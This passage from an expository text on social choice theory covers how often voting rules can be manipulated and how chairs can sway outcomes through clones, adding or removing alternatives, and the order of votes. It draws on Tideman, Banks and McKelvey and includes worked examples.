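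The theorem does not apply to this mechanism because outcomes now include payments and everyone prefers to pay less, which rules out some preferences. The mechanism also requires that voters can put a price on every alternative and that they value a pound equally whatever the group decides. It gives people with more money more influence, which is one reason it suits a group of firms better than an electorate. It also compares the intensity of different people's preferences, which Arrow refused to do.

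### How often a lie pays

The theorem guarantees only that a rule is manipulable for some profile, and such profiles could in principle be very rare. Determining how often manipulation is possible requires a model of the electorate. Under the usual model, impartial culture, each voter is equally likely to have any strict ranking, independently of the other voters.

With three voters and three alternatives, there are 216 equally likely profiles, few enough to check them all. The figures below count the profiles in which at least one voter who knew the others' honest ballots could gain by lying. Ties go to the alphabetically first alternative.

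| Rule | Manipulable profiles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential majority voting, order x, y, z | 24 | 11.1% |
| Plurality | 36 | 16.7% |
| Borda count | 51 | 23.6% |

The plurality figure comes from the 48 profiles in which the three voters' first choices all differ. If two voters share a first choice, it wins and the third voter cannot change the result. When all three differ, x wins the tie, and a supporter of y or z who ranks x last gains by voting for their second choice instead. At least one of them ranks x last in 36 of the 48 profiles. Under sequential voting, 12 of the 24 manipulable profiles are majority cycles. The other 12 have a Condorcet winner, which a voter can defeat by creating a false cycle.

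These figures don't carry over to large elections. One voter can change the result only when it is extremely close, and under impartial culture the chance of that is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of voters. Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2008 that, under this model and for most common rules, coalitions much smaller than the square root of the number of voters can rarely change the result, while much larger ones nearly always can. In an electorate of 10,000, the threshold is around 100 voters.

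Other work gives a lower bound on how often rules in general can be manipulated. Falik and Friedgut (2012), in *Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, describe a series of "robust" versions of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and credit Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz with the final one. Under that version, if a rule differs substantially from every non-manipulable rule, the share of profiles that a single voter can manipulate is at least one divided by a polynomial in the numbers of voters and alternatives. The share can therefore shrink as the electorate grows, but not exponentially fast.

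Computational difficulty is only a limited safeguard against misreporting. Under plurality and Borda, a voter can find a successful lie whenever one exists by putting first the alternative they want to elect, then filling each lower place in turn with any alternative that doesn't make theirs lose. Under the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, the same problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and the case a voter faces may be easier.

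Impartial culture describes real electorates poorly because voters' opinions are correlated. Its percentages are useful mainly for comparing rules, and they overstate the danger of manipulation wherever voters know little about one another. Grossi notes that under the Borda count, any false ballot that sometimes gives a voter a better result than the honest ballot also sometimes gives a worse one, so a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots cannot lie without risk.

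### How strategy-proofness became linked to IIA

Step 4 of the proof turned a strategy-proof rule for choosing one winner into a group ranking that satisfies IIA. Satterthwaite showed that, with three or more alternatives and no ties, the strategy-proof social choice functions under which every alternative can win correspond one-to-one with the social welfare functions that satisfy IIA and weak Pareto. Each choice function picks the top alternative in the matching group ranking.

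Vannucci quotes Satterthwaite's view that this provides "a strong new justification" for Arrow's conditions, and cites the mathematician Donald Saari's summary that "A nonmanipulable system satisfies IIA." Arrow had defended IIA as a guard against changes to the agenda, and Satterthwaite's work made it look like a guard against misreported preferences as well.

The two impossibility theorems imply that the correspondence only matches dictatorships with dictatorships. With ten voters, it matches ten dictatorial choice functions to ten dictatorial ranking functions. We therefore can't conclude from it that adding IIA to an acceptable rule would make that rule harder to manipulate, because the correspondence includes no acceptable rules.

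Saari's summary is also too broad. *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (2022) shows that when only two alternatives can win, a non-manipulable choice may still depend on how voters rank the others. For example, suppose voter 1 chooses between x and y. If voter 1 is indifferent between them, voter 2 chooses if voter 1 ranks z first, and voter 3 chooses otherwise. If that voter is indifferent too, x wins. Voter 1's opinion of z can therefore decide between x and y, but nobody can gain by lying, because that opinion matters only when voter 1 is indifferent between x and y.

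When the outcome is a whole ranking, the link depends on what counts as a gain. Suppose three voters adopt whichever ranking at least two of them submit, or voter 1's if all three differ. Voter 1 ranks the alternatives x, y, z, voter 2 ranks them z, y, x, and voter 3 ranks them z, x, y. All three rankings differ, so the group adopts x, y, z. If voter 3 submits z, y, x instead, the group adopts z, y, x. The group's ranking then matches voter 3's true ranking in placing z above both x and y, but no longer in placing x above y.

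*Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (Dokow and Falik, 2018) distinguishes three standards for what counts as manipulation. Voter 3 has manipulated if a gain on any pair is enough. Voter 3 has also manipulated if the outcome must match the voter's true preferences on more pairs than before, since the number rises from one to two. But if a gain must come without any loss, voter 3 has not manipulated.

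Only the first standard directly implies IIA. Suppose a voter could change the group's order of x and y by switching to another ballot that ranks x and y the same way. One of the two ballots produces the group order the voter prefers, so a voter whose true ranking is the other ballot would gain on that pair by lying. A rule that is immune to gains on any pair must therefore satisfy IIA, and Arrow's theorem applies. Under the third standard, Dokow and Falik construct rules that treat all voters alike and can't be manipulated. With three alternatives, those rules also pass the pair-counting test.

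Sato (2015), in *Bounded response and the equivalence of nonmanipulability and independence of irrelevant alternatives*, obtained a closer equivalence by adding a kind of continuity called bounded response. A rule that turns rankings without ties into a group ranking without ties satisfies bounded response if, when one voter swaps two neighbouring alternatives, the group ranking changes by at most one swap of neighbours. The majority-or-voter-1 rule fails this condition because the group ranking reverses completely when voter 3 swaps x and y.

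The monotonicity condition in Sato's theorem is mild. If the group ranks x above y and one voter then moves x from just below y to just above it, the group must still rank x above y. Sato proved that a rule satisfies bounded response and is non-manipulable if and only if it satisfies this condition and IIA.

He considered four meanings of "non-manipulable". Two compare the whole group ranking with the voter's own, and the other two concern the alternatives the group would choose under that ranking, either from the full set or from each of its subsets. Under bounded response, all four are equivalent.

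The theorem applies to any "connected" set of permitted rankings, meaning that any ranking in the set can be turned into any other by swapping adjacent alternatives without leaving the set. The set of all strict rankings is connected, and so is the set of rankings that are single-peaked on a given line. The theorem is more useful on the single-peaked set because, as Savaglio and Vannucci point out, majority voting satisfies all its conditions there, so the equivalence describes a rule that people might use. On the full set, only dictatorships satisfy the conditions if every group ranking must be possible.

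Sato's theorem depends heavily on bounded response. Muto and Sato (2016) found that with four or more alternatives, bounded response and one weak axiom together imply dictatorship. Vannucci objects that such continuity conditions are far from innocuous, and that neither Satterthwaite's theorem nor Sato's settles what strategy-proofness requires of social welfare functions in general, which allow ties. This seems right, since the two theorems explain how IIA got its reputation as a condition against lying but don't show that every strategy-proof way of forming a group ranking must satisfy it.

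### The fixed agenda

All these results come from comparing different ballots on the same alternatives. Even for subsets, Sato tests only whether a voter could gain by lying once the subset is given, and no one in the model picks it.

As in the three-voter cycle, a chair who picks the two alternatives for a strategy-proof vote can steer the result, even when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose the members of the budget committee vote honestly and prefer whichever amount is closer to their peak. If the chair offers only 3 million and 8 million, the member whose peak is 5 million votes for 3 million, which wins by three votes to two. If the chair offers 1 million and 8 million instead, the same member votes for 8 million, which wins.

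Payments can even create a new reason to manipulate the agenda. In the pivot mechanism example, x wins whether or not z is available. But without z, voter 1 displaces y, which is worth 30 to the other two voters, compared with 20 for x. Voter 1 then pays 10 instead of 50, and so would gain 40 by keeping z off the agenda.

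## Adding and removing alternatives

In the pivot example, voter 1 wants z off the agenda only to save money, because x wins either way. More often, people add or remove an alternative to change the winner, and this can work even if every voter is honest. Suppose that each voter has a single ranking of the whole admissible set. An honest ballot on a smaller agenda is then the same ranking with the missing alternatives crossed out. A chair may change the agenda, a candidate may withdraw to help someone else, or the agenda may change by accident, as in Arrow's example of a candidate who dies after the voters have filed their rankings.

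### Copies of an alternative

Suppose 100 people choose between a and b under plurality, and b wins by 55 votes to 45. Somebody then adds b′, a near-copy of b. The 45 supporters of a still vote for a. Of the other 55 voters, 30 choose b and 25 choose b′, so a wins even though a majority prefers both b and b′ to a. This is called vote splitting, and b′ is a spoiler, a losing alternative whose presence changes the winner.

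Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recalls doing this at the age of 12, when running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle. After a quick calculation, Tideman nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. Tideman got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. If Charlotte's supporters all had Michelle as their second choice, Michelle would have won a two-way race by 23 to 13.

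Under the Borda count, a copy has the opposite effect and can make the original alternative win. Suppose five voters prefer a to b and four prefer b to a, so a wins. If someone then inserts b′ directly below b on every ballot, b wins by 13 points to 10.

| Agenda | a | b | b′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 5 | 4 | – |
| a, b and b′ | 10 | 13 | 4 |

When b′ is added, each existing alternative gains a point from every voter who ranks it above b′. All nine voters rank b above b′, so b gains nine points. Only the five voters who prefer a to b rank a above b′, so a gains five.

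More copies have a larger effect. If p voters prefer a, q voters prefer b, and there are k copies just below b, then a has (k + 1)p points and b has (k + 1)q + kp. So b wins whenever (k + 1)q is greater than p. With eight copies, b would win even if only one voter in nine preferred it to a. But the supporters of a can retaliate by inserting a copy of a directly below a. If there is also a single copy of b, the totals become 19 for a and 17 for b. The result then depends on which side can think of more copies.

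An opponent of b under plurality needs to add a similar alternative that some of b's supporters will prefer to b. Under Borda, a supporter of b needs to add a slightly worse version that everyone will rank just below b, such as b with a small, pointless drawback.

A candidate can be a spoiler without entering or leaving the race. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) defines spoilers by how voters rank them. A is a spoiler for B if B would defeat C with A near the bottom of every ballot, but loses to C once some voters move A up. Under plurality and Borda, moving A to the bottom of every ballot has the same effect on the contest between B and C as removing A.

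### Independence of clones

Tideman turned these examples into a test for voting rules. A set containing at least two of the alternatives, but not all of them, is a set of clones if no voter ranks an alternative from outside the set between two members or level with one. A rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether a particular outside alternative wins or whether some member of the set wins.

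The definition refers only to rankings, so two candidates with opposite programmes are clones if every voter ranks them side by side. The three-voter cycle from the schools example has no clones, because each alternative is in the middle of some voter's ranking and so separates the other two.

Clones can also appear without any intent to manipulate. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2014), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*, imagine several algorithms voting on how a robot should cross a stream. The robot can put on boots and wade, or walk to a bridge. If someone lists "left boot first" and "right boot first" as separate plans, there are three alternatives instead of two, and it would be odd if that changed the robot's route.

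The single transferable vote passes the test. In the plurality example, it eliminates b′, whose 25 supporters all have b as their next choice, and b then beats a by 55 to 45. In general, when the rule eliminates a clone, that clone's votes go to any remaining clones, so the last clone ends up with the votes it would have had if it had been the only clone on the ballot.

Of the 13 rules that Tideman examined, only one other passed, and it declares a tie whenever there is a cycle at the top. Plurality, Borda and most of the rest failed. Freeman and colleagues proved that every rule that awards points by position also fails, except trivial ones that give every position the same number of points. They also proved that, among rules that repeatedly eliminate the alternative with the fewest points, only the single transferable vote is independent of clones.

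Sequential majority voting fails too, at least if the chair can choose where to put the new alternative. In the three-voter cycle, z wins when the order is x, y, z. If the chair adds y′, a clone of y, at the end, y′ beats z by two votes to one and wins.

The single transferable vote sometimes rejects a Condorcet winner, so Tideman designed a new rule, ranked pairs, to combine independence of clones with the election of Condorcet winners. Here is how it works with nine voters, of whom

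- four rank x, y, z;
- three rank y, z, x;
- two rank z, x, y.

The majorities form a cycle: y beats z by 7 to 2, x beats y by 6 to 3, and z beats x by 5 to 4. Ranked pairs starts with the largest majority and places y above z, then places x above y. These two decisions put x above z, so the rule discards the 5–4 majority for z over x, and the group ranking is x, y, z. A clone of y would beat z by 7 to 2 and lose to x by 6 to 3, just as y does, so adding it would leave x the winner.

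Tideman's original version of ranked pairs was not always independent of clones when there were ties. Zavist and Tideman's *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (1989) removed these exceptions with a tie-breaking rule. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) lists Schulze's rule, which compares chains of majority victories, as also independent of clones.

Independence of clones therefore prevents a chair from making b beat or lose to an outsider by adding or removing alternatives that every voter ranks next to b. It doesn't prevent the chair from replacing b with b′. If b is a bill and b′ is the same bill with a favour for one company attached, the chair may be manipulating the agenda solely to pass that favour.

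Nor does it protect against the removal of an alternative that isn't a clone. An election in Alaska in 2022 used the single transferable vote, which Americans usually call instant-runoff voting. Mary Peltola won, ahead of Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. According to *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023), Begich would have won if Palin had not been a candidate. These invented figures reproduce the pattern:

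| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Peltola | Begich | Palin |
| 31 | Palin | Begich | Peltola |
| 15 | Begich | Palin | Peltola |
| 14 | Begich | Peltola | Palin |

Begich has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and Peltola then beats Palin by 54 to 46. The 31 voters who put Palin first prefer Begich to Peltola, but the count never uses that preference. If Palin does not run, they vote for Begich, who beats Peltola by 60 to 40.

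### Near-copies

Palin and Begich are almost clones here because only the 14 voters in the last row rank Peltola between them. Perfect clones are rare in large elections. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) examined the complete ballots from 1,070 local elections in Scotland and found no perfect clones, although parties often had several candidates in the same contest. The test's practical value therefore depends on what happens when a few voters rank another alternative between two near-clones.

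The single transferable vote offers some protection when there are three candidates. Delemazure proved that if at most one-third of voters rank one candidate between the other two, and the rule produces a single winner, then at least one of those other two can be removed without changing whether the winner comes from that pair. In the Alaska figures, Peltola still wins if Begich is removed.

With four or more candidates, even that guarantee disappears. Delemazure's counterexample works for an electorate of any large size. This is the version with 1,001 voters:

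| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 249 | a, b, c, d |
| 249 | b, a, c, d |
| 249 | d, a, b, c |
| 250 | c, d, a, b |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |
| 2 | b, d, a, c |

Only the last four voters rank another candidate between a and b. When all four candidates are present, d is eliminated first with 249 votes, which pass to a. Then c is eliminated, and a beats b by 750 to 251. Without b, a starts with 500 votes, d with 251 and c with 250. In this case c is eliminated first, all of c's votes pass to d, and d beats a by 501 to 500. If a is removed instead of b, d beats b by the same margin.

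Delemazure proved similar results for ranked pairs and Schulze's rule, so under all three rules even a tiny departure from perfect cloning can matter. But the profiles that show this are very finely balanced. In the Scottish elections, and in rankings from skating judges and small deliberating groups, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the result. The effect was strongest for the rules that are independent of perfect clones. Independence of clones therefore seems to be good evidence, though not a guarantee, that a rule handles near-copies well.

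### Removing the first or last alternative

The economist Peyton Young proposed a different condition, local independence of irrelevant alternatives (local IIA), for rules that produce a full group ranking. It requires that removing the first or last alternative in that ranking leave the order of the others unchanged.

Plurality and Borda both fail. In each of the opening examples b′ comes last, yet removing it reverses the order of a and b.

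Young proved that Kemeny's rule satisfies local IIA. This rule chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counting one disagreement each time a voter ranks a pair of alternatives the other way round. For the nine voters above, the ranking x, y, z has 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 disagreements, fewer than any other. Removing x leaves y above z. If the voters disagreed less with z, y than with y, z, then x, z, y would have had fewer disagreements than x, y, z, since the disagreements that involve x are the same in both. The same argument shows that removing z leaves x above y.

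Under local IIA, a chair can still remove the winner, but the runner-up then wins. Removing the last-ranked alternative achieves nothing. A chair can repeat these removals at either end without reversing the order of any two alternatives that remain.

Alternatives in the middle have no such protection. If the chair removes y from the nine-voter example, z beats x by 5 to 4, so the alternative that came last now comes first. Conversely, if the agenda is {x, z}, a chair who prefers x can add y, which comes second and makes x win.

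Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022), in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, split local IIA into one condition on removing the top-ranked alternative and another on removing the bottom-ranked one. The single transferable vote, if it ranks candidates in reverse order of elimination, satisfies only the second, because removing the candidate who would have been eliminated first just skips a round. Removing the winner can reverse the order of the others. In the Alaska figures, the ranking is Peltola, Palin, Begich, but without Peltola, Begich beats Palin by 69 to 31.

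Kemeny's rule is not independent of clones. Tideman gives an example with 48 voters in which v beats x by a margin of 18 votes, x beats y by 16, and y beats v by 14. With these three alternatives, Kemeny's rule overrides the smallest margin and v wins. Tideman then adds w, a clone of v, and z, a clone of y. Ranking v and w above y and z now overrides four margins of 14, a total of 56, while ranking y and z above x overrides only two margins of 16, a total of 32, so y wins. Ranked pairs still elects v, because it takes the majorities in order of size and never adds them up.

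Ranked pairs also satisfies local IIA when there are no ties. It ignores a majority only if a chain of larger majorities already implies the opposite order. An alternative that finishes first or last can't be an intermediate link in such a chain, so removing it leaves the other decisions unchanged.

| Rule | Independent of clones | Can drop the last without reordering the rest | Can drop the first without reordering the rest |
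|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | No | No |
| Borda count | No | No | No |
| Single transferable vote | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kemeny's rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ranked pairs, without ties | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even ranked pairs can be manipulated by removing y from the nine-voter example, because y is neither a clone nor at either end of the ranking.

### What happens to a Condorcet winner

Removing an alternative doesn't affect how anyone ranks the others, so a Condorcet winner still beats every remaining rival no matter how many the chair removes. Under any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, removing alternatives can therefore defeat the Condorcet winner only if the winner itself is removed.

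Under other rules, a Condorcet winner can lose its victory when another candidate withdraws. In the stylised American election, Gore is the Condorcet winner but leads Bush by only 1,000 votes under plurality. If Buchanan withdraws, his 1,000 supporters move to Bush, and Gore and Bush tie.

Some protection against deletion remains when a profile has no Condorcet winner. The Smith set is the smallest group of alternatives that each beat every alternative outside the group. In the three-voter cycle it is {x, y, z}, and a fourth option that everyone ranked last would be outside it. Delemazure notes that under ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and Kemeny's rule, removing an alternative outside the Smith set does not change the winner. Delemazure also cites evidence that most large elections have a Condorcet winner and that the Smith set in the others seldom has more than three members. Under these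 rules, a chair would therefore rarely gain by deleting a losing alternative.

Adding alternatives is more dangerous than removing them, because a new alternative may beat the Condorcet winner. If the schools committee considers only no aid (x) and aid to public schools (y), x wins by two votes to one. Adding aid to all schools (z) leaves no Condorcet winner, because z beats x but loses to y. Someone who wants y can therefore add z and have the committee vote first between x and z, then between the winner and y. Then z eliminates x, and y beats z, even though a majority prefers x to y.

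A newcomer that loses to the Condorcet winner can't do this. A newcomer that beats every existing alternative becomes the new Condorcet winner. That is hard to call an abuse, since a majority prefers the newcomer to whatever the group would otherwise have chosen.

### How hard it is to find the right change

A chair who knows that some addition or deletion would work still has to find it. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick studied this problem in a 1992 paper, *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* They assumed that the chair knows every ballot and wants a particular candidate, c, to be the sole winner. The chair may add any number of candidates from a given pool, or delete candidates up to a given limit. Later work usually limits additions as well, as *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control* (2010) explains.

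For each kind of control, a voting rule can be immune, vulnerable or resistant. It is immune if the chair can never succeed. It is vulnerable if the chair can sometimes succeed and a fast algorithm can determine when. It is resistant if the chair can sometimes succeed but determining when is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

The 1992 paper covered plurality and what computer scientists call Condorcet voting, which elects the Condorcet winner, or nobody if there isn't one. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) added approval voting, in which voters say yes or no to each candidate and the candidate with the most yeses wins. It also studied chairs who try to prevent c from being the sole winner without deleting c.

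| The chair's aim and method | Plurality | Condorcet | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make c win by adding candidates | Resistant | Immune | Immune |
| Make c win by deleting candidates | Resistant | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Stop c by adding candidates | Resistant | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Stop c by deleting candidates | Resistant | Immune | Immune |

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved the results for plurality and Condorcet voting in the top two rows, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved the rest.

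The results in the Condorcet column follow from pairwise votes. If c isn't already the Condorcet winner, some rival beats or ties with c, and adding candidates won't change that. The chair can make c win only by deleting every such rival, which is possible if their number is within the deletion limit. If c is already the Condorcet winner, the chair can stop c by adding a candidate who beats or ties with c, if the pool contains one, but not by deleting other candidates.

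Approval voting gives the same pattern, assuming that adding or removing a candidate doesn't change which of the others each voter approves. But Tideman points out that voters might approve only their favourite, in which case the treasurer election would have had the same result under approval voting. If each voter always approves only their favourite among the candidates standing, approval voting is equivalent to plurality and loses its immunity.

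Plurality is harder to control because adding a candidate affects several vote totals at once. A new candidate who takes votes from c's main rival may also take some from c, and a second newcomer may take votes from the first. The chair therefore has to consider combinations of new candidates. Twenty potential candidates can form 1,048,576 combinations, and each further candidate doubles the number.

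*Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010) describes how researchers have used such hardness results as "shields". Assuming that the chair knows every ballot makes this protection look stronger because, as Hemaspaandra and colleagues observe, full knowledge is a special case of partial knowledge. A problem that is hard with full knowledge therefore remains hard in a model that allows any amount of knowledge.

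As with misreporting, however, the hardness is only a worst-case result. It also depends on having many candidates, and most elections have few. With ten potential candidates there are only 1,024 combinations, and an ordinary computer can try them all. Hardness might protect better against manipulation in automated settings with thousands of alternatives, such as the ranking of web pages, which Hemaspaandra and colleagues also had in mind. Even there, a worst-case result does not establish how often the hard cases occur.

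A chair also needs to find only one change that works in the current election, not a method that works in every election. An obvious first guess is to add someone who resembles the strongest rival. Tideman did this at age 12 under plurality, the only rule in the table that resists all four kinds of control.

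## Changing the order of votes

A chair who must put every alternative to the vote can still decide which ones are compared first. In the three-voter cycle, reversing the order changed the winner from z to x, though no ballot changed. The chair's power over the result depends on what the majority prefers and on whether the voters look ahead.

### Path independence

Groups often choose in stages. A firm with twelve job applicants might give six applications to each of two panels and then choose between the panels' favourites. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, studied when the division into stages makes no difference. Let C(S) be whatever the group chooses from a set S. The group's choices are path independent if, for any two sets A and B,

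C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)).

Path independence means that choosing from everything at once gives the same result as choosing from each part and then choosing among the winners. Plott called the staged method "divide and conquer". Savaglio and Vannucci use the same phrase for a different idea, treating the choice of agenda and the misreporting of preferences as separate design problems.

A group that always picks the top alternative of one transitive ranking satisfies the formula. The best alternative in A ∪ B belongs to A or to B. Nothing in either set ranks above it, so it wins within its own set and then beats the winner of the other. The same argument applies if the group divides the alternatives further, so every order of votes leads to the same result.

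The three-voter cycle violates the formula. Choosing first between x and y leads to z, but choosing first between y and z leads to x, so C({x, y, z}) would have to equal both. Calling the result a three-way tie doesn't satisfy the formula, because a three-way tie is not the same result as x alone or z alone.

So a group that always picks a single winner can be path independent only if its pairwise choices form a ranking. A group can avoid this requirement by letting more alternatives survive, for example by discarding an alternative only when there is another available one that every voter prefers. That rule is path independent, but in the three-voter cycle it discards nothing, so whoever breaks the tie makes the decision.

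Order can also matter when a group answers linked questions. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) models groups that consider propositions one at a time and treat each answer as binding on later ones. In the earlier court example, majorities affirm both the contract and the breach, yet a majority would find for the defendant. If the court votes on the verdict last, its first two answers require it to find for the plaintiff. If it votes on the verdict first, the defendant wins, and the court must then deny either the contract or the breach, whichever it considers last.

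List adds that order dependence can make lying worthwhile even if nobody changes the order, as it did for the first judge in that example.

### Two procedures as decision trees

The amendment and successive procedures both have the shape of a tree in which each fork is a majority vote. With the order x, y, z, this is the tree for the amendment procedure:

```
x against y
├── x wins: x against z
│           ├── x
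│           └── z
└── y wins: y against z
            ├── y
            └── z
```

The successive procedure has a simpler tree:

```
Accept x?
├── yes: x
└── no: accept y?
        ├── yes: y
        └── no: z
```

In the first tree, z appears on both branches, so the first vote only settles whether x or y will face z. With m alternatives, the amendment procedure always takes m − 1 votes, and its tree has 2ᵐ⁻¹ endpoints. The successive tree has m endpoints, and the procedure may end after one vote. With ten alternatives, the amendment tree has 512 endpoints and the successive tree has ten.

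### Honest and far-sighted voters

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives the following example, here with different letters. Three voters choose among four policies.

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | d | a |
| 3 | c | d | a | b |

By majority, a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. In the two remaining contests, c beats a and d beats b. All three voters prefer d to a, and the other majorities are two to one.

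Suppose the chair uses the amendment procedure with the order d, c, b, a. Honest voters replace d with c, then c with b, then b with a. They adopt a, although they all prefer d.

In 1969 the voting theorist Robin Farquharson worked out what happens when voters foresee the later votes, and he called this way of voting sophisticated. The outcome can be found by working backward through the tree of possible votes, starting with the last ones.

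1. In the last vote, honesty is best because nothing follows. Both d and c would beat a, but b would lose to it.
2. In the second vote, supporting b therefore amounts to supporting a. A majority prefers c to a, and everyone prefers d to a, so b loses to whichever of them it meets.
3. The first vote is then a real choice between d and c, and c wins.

Voter 2 decides the outcome by voting for c in the second round despite preferring b, because b would go on to lose to a, voter 2's last choice. This false vote is strategic manipulation, and it protects the committee from the chair's manipulation of the agenda.

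Far-sighted voters predict how later votes will go and expect others to do the same. Barberà and Gerber (2017) explain in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* that if nobody is indifferent between alternatives, this reasoning always leads to exactly one outcome. The outcome depends only on which alternative wins each pairwise contest.

Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, uses a quicker method that Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast devised for the amendment procedure. We work from the last alternative in the order to the first, keeping an alternative only if it beats everything kept so far. The last one kept wins. For the order d, c, b, a, we keep a, drop b because it loses to a, keep c because it beats a, and drop d because it loses to c, so c wins.

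If voters are far-sighted, an alternative in last place can win only if no other alternative beats it, which makes it the Condorcet winner. First place, however, is the least favourable when voters are honest. Barberà and Gerber prove that, under simple majority with an odd number of far-sighted voters, any alternative that can win from some place in the order can also win from first place if the chair arranges the others suitably. A chair who misjudges whether voters are far-sighted or honest may therefore put a favourite in the least favourable place.

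### McKelvey's theorem

If voters are honest and the chair can only reorder a fixed list, the chair can obtain any policy in the Smith set, but no other. In the four-policy example, the Smith set contains all four policies. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that when policies vary in several dimensions, such as spending on schools and on roads, the chair can usually obtain almost any policy.

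McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, assumed that each voter's preferences can be represented by a continuous utility function and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Virtually all possible policies then generally belong to one majority cycle, so a series of proposals, each beating the one before, can lead from almost any policy to almost any other. McKelvey concluded that a suitable agenda can lead to virtually any policy, even one that every voter likes less than some other policy.

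Suppose, for example, that three voters have £120,000 to divide, each cares only about their own share, and the current plan gives each of them £40,000.

| Vote | New proposal (£ thousand) | Voters in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 60, 0 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 70, 0, 50 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 0, 10, 110 | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | 1, 11, 0 | 1 and 2 |

Each proposal beats the one before it by two votes to one. After four votes, the group has left £108,000 unspent, and all three voters have less than they started with.

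The theorem assumes that voters never look ahead and that the chair knows what they want, can make any proposal, and can hold as many votes as needed. These assumptions strongly favor the chair. The theorem also requires more than one dimension, because with single-peaked preferences along a line, the median position wins whatever the order of votes.

Feld, Grofman and Miller found significant limits on what a chair can achieve by ordering the votes, even when voters are honest. In their model, each voter has an ideal point on a map of policies and prefers whichever proposal is nearer to it. A median line is a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side, and the "yolk" is the smallest circle that touches every median line. A winning proposal can be farther from the centre of the yolk than the proposal it replaces, but by no more than twice the yolk's radius. If the radius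 is 1, a chair who starts at the centre needs at least ten votes to reach a point 20 units away. Moving towards the centre is much easier, so the three researchers expect plausible agendas to produce fairly central results.

### The Banks set

Far-sighted voters limit the chair more severely. Banks identified exactly which alternatives a chair can obtain under the amendment procedure when the number of voters is odd, no voter is indifferent between alternatives, and the chair announces in advance the order in which every alternative will come to a vote.

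A chain is a set of alternatives that majority voting ranks without a cycle, and it is maximal if adding any other alternative would create a cycle. Banks proved that an alternative can win under some order of votes if and only if it is at the top of a maximal chain. Miller, Grofman and Feld named the set of these alternatives the Banks set.

The four-policy example has three maximal chains: c above d above a, d above a above b, and b above c. The chair can therefore get c, d or b. Policy a can't win under any order because it beats only b, and the chain with a above b isn't maximal, since d fits on top of it.

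The chair can obtain b with the order a, d, b, c. In the final vote, c would beat either a or d but lose to b. A majority prefers b to c, so the voters choose b in the second vote, whichever of a and d won the first.

Far-sighted voters never adopt an alternative if everyone prefers another one on the agenda. If everyone prefers d to a, then d beats a and everything that a beats, so d can always go on top of a chain headed by a. More generally, one alternative covers another if it beats both that alternative and everything that alternative beats. Nicholas Miller proved in 1980 that far-sighted voters never choose a covered alternative under the amendment procedure, and Banks later showed that they also reject some uncovered ones. In one of Banks's examples, six of nine alternatives are uncovered but only five can win.

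The chair still has some influence over the outcome. Banks proved that if there is no Condorcet winner, at least three alternatives can win. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) obtain the same set of possible winners from a model of how agendas form in *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*.

### Successive voting and majority quotas

Under the successive procedure, looking ahead protects voters less. Take the order a, b, c, d. If the voters reject a and b, they will choose c over d. They would accept b to avoid c, and they would accept a to avoid b. So a wins, even though all three voters prefer d to a.

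In effect, the far-sighted voters compare d with c, then the winner with b, then the winner with a. Honest voters hold the same contests under the amendment procedure when the order is d, c, b, a. The same reversal works for any order and any number of alternatives. A chair who faces far-sighted voters under the successive procedure can therefore obtain any alternative in the Smith set, as Miller proved in 1977.

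The four policies have 24 possible orders. The table shows how many of them make each policy win.

| Winner | Amendment, honest voters | Amendment, far-sighted voters | Successive, far-sighted voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| c | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| d | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Barberà and Gerber extended the comparison to other voting thresholds. In their model, the earlier option at each vote wins if it gets at least q of the n votes, and otherwise the later one wins. They assume that voters are far-sighted and that the chair must include every alternative. For every quota and every profile, the chair can get any outcome under the successive procedure that is possible under the amendment procedure, and sometimes more. They conclude that the amendment procedure is better wherever agenda manipulation is a concern. This advantage depends on voters looking ahead, because when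 voters are honest, the chair can reach the whole Smith set under the amendment procedure too.

Under either procedure, the order of votes makes no difference if and only if some alternative reaches the quota against every rival and no rival reaches the quota against it. Raising the quota makes the first requirement harder to meet and the second easier. Simple majority leaves the chair powerless on the largest set of profiles.

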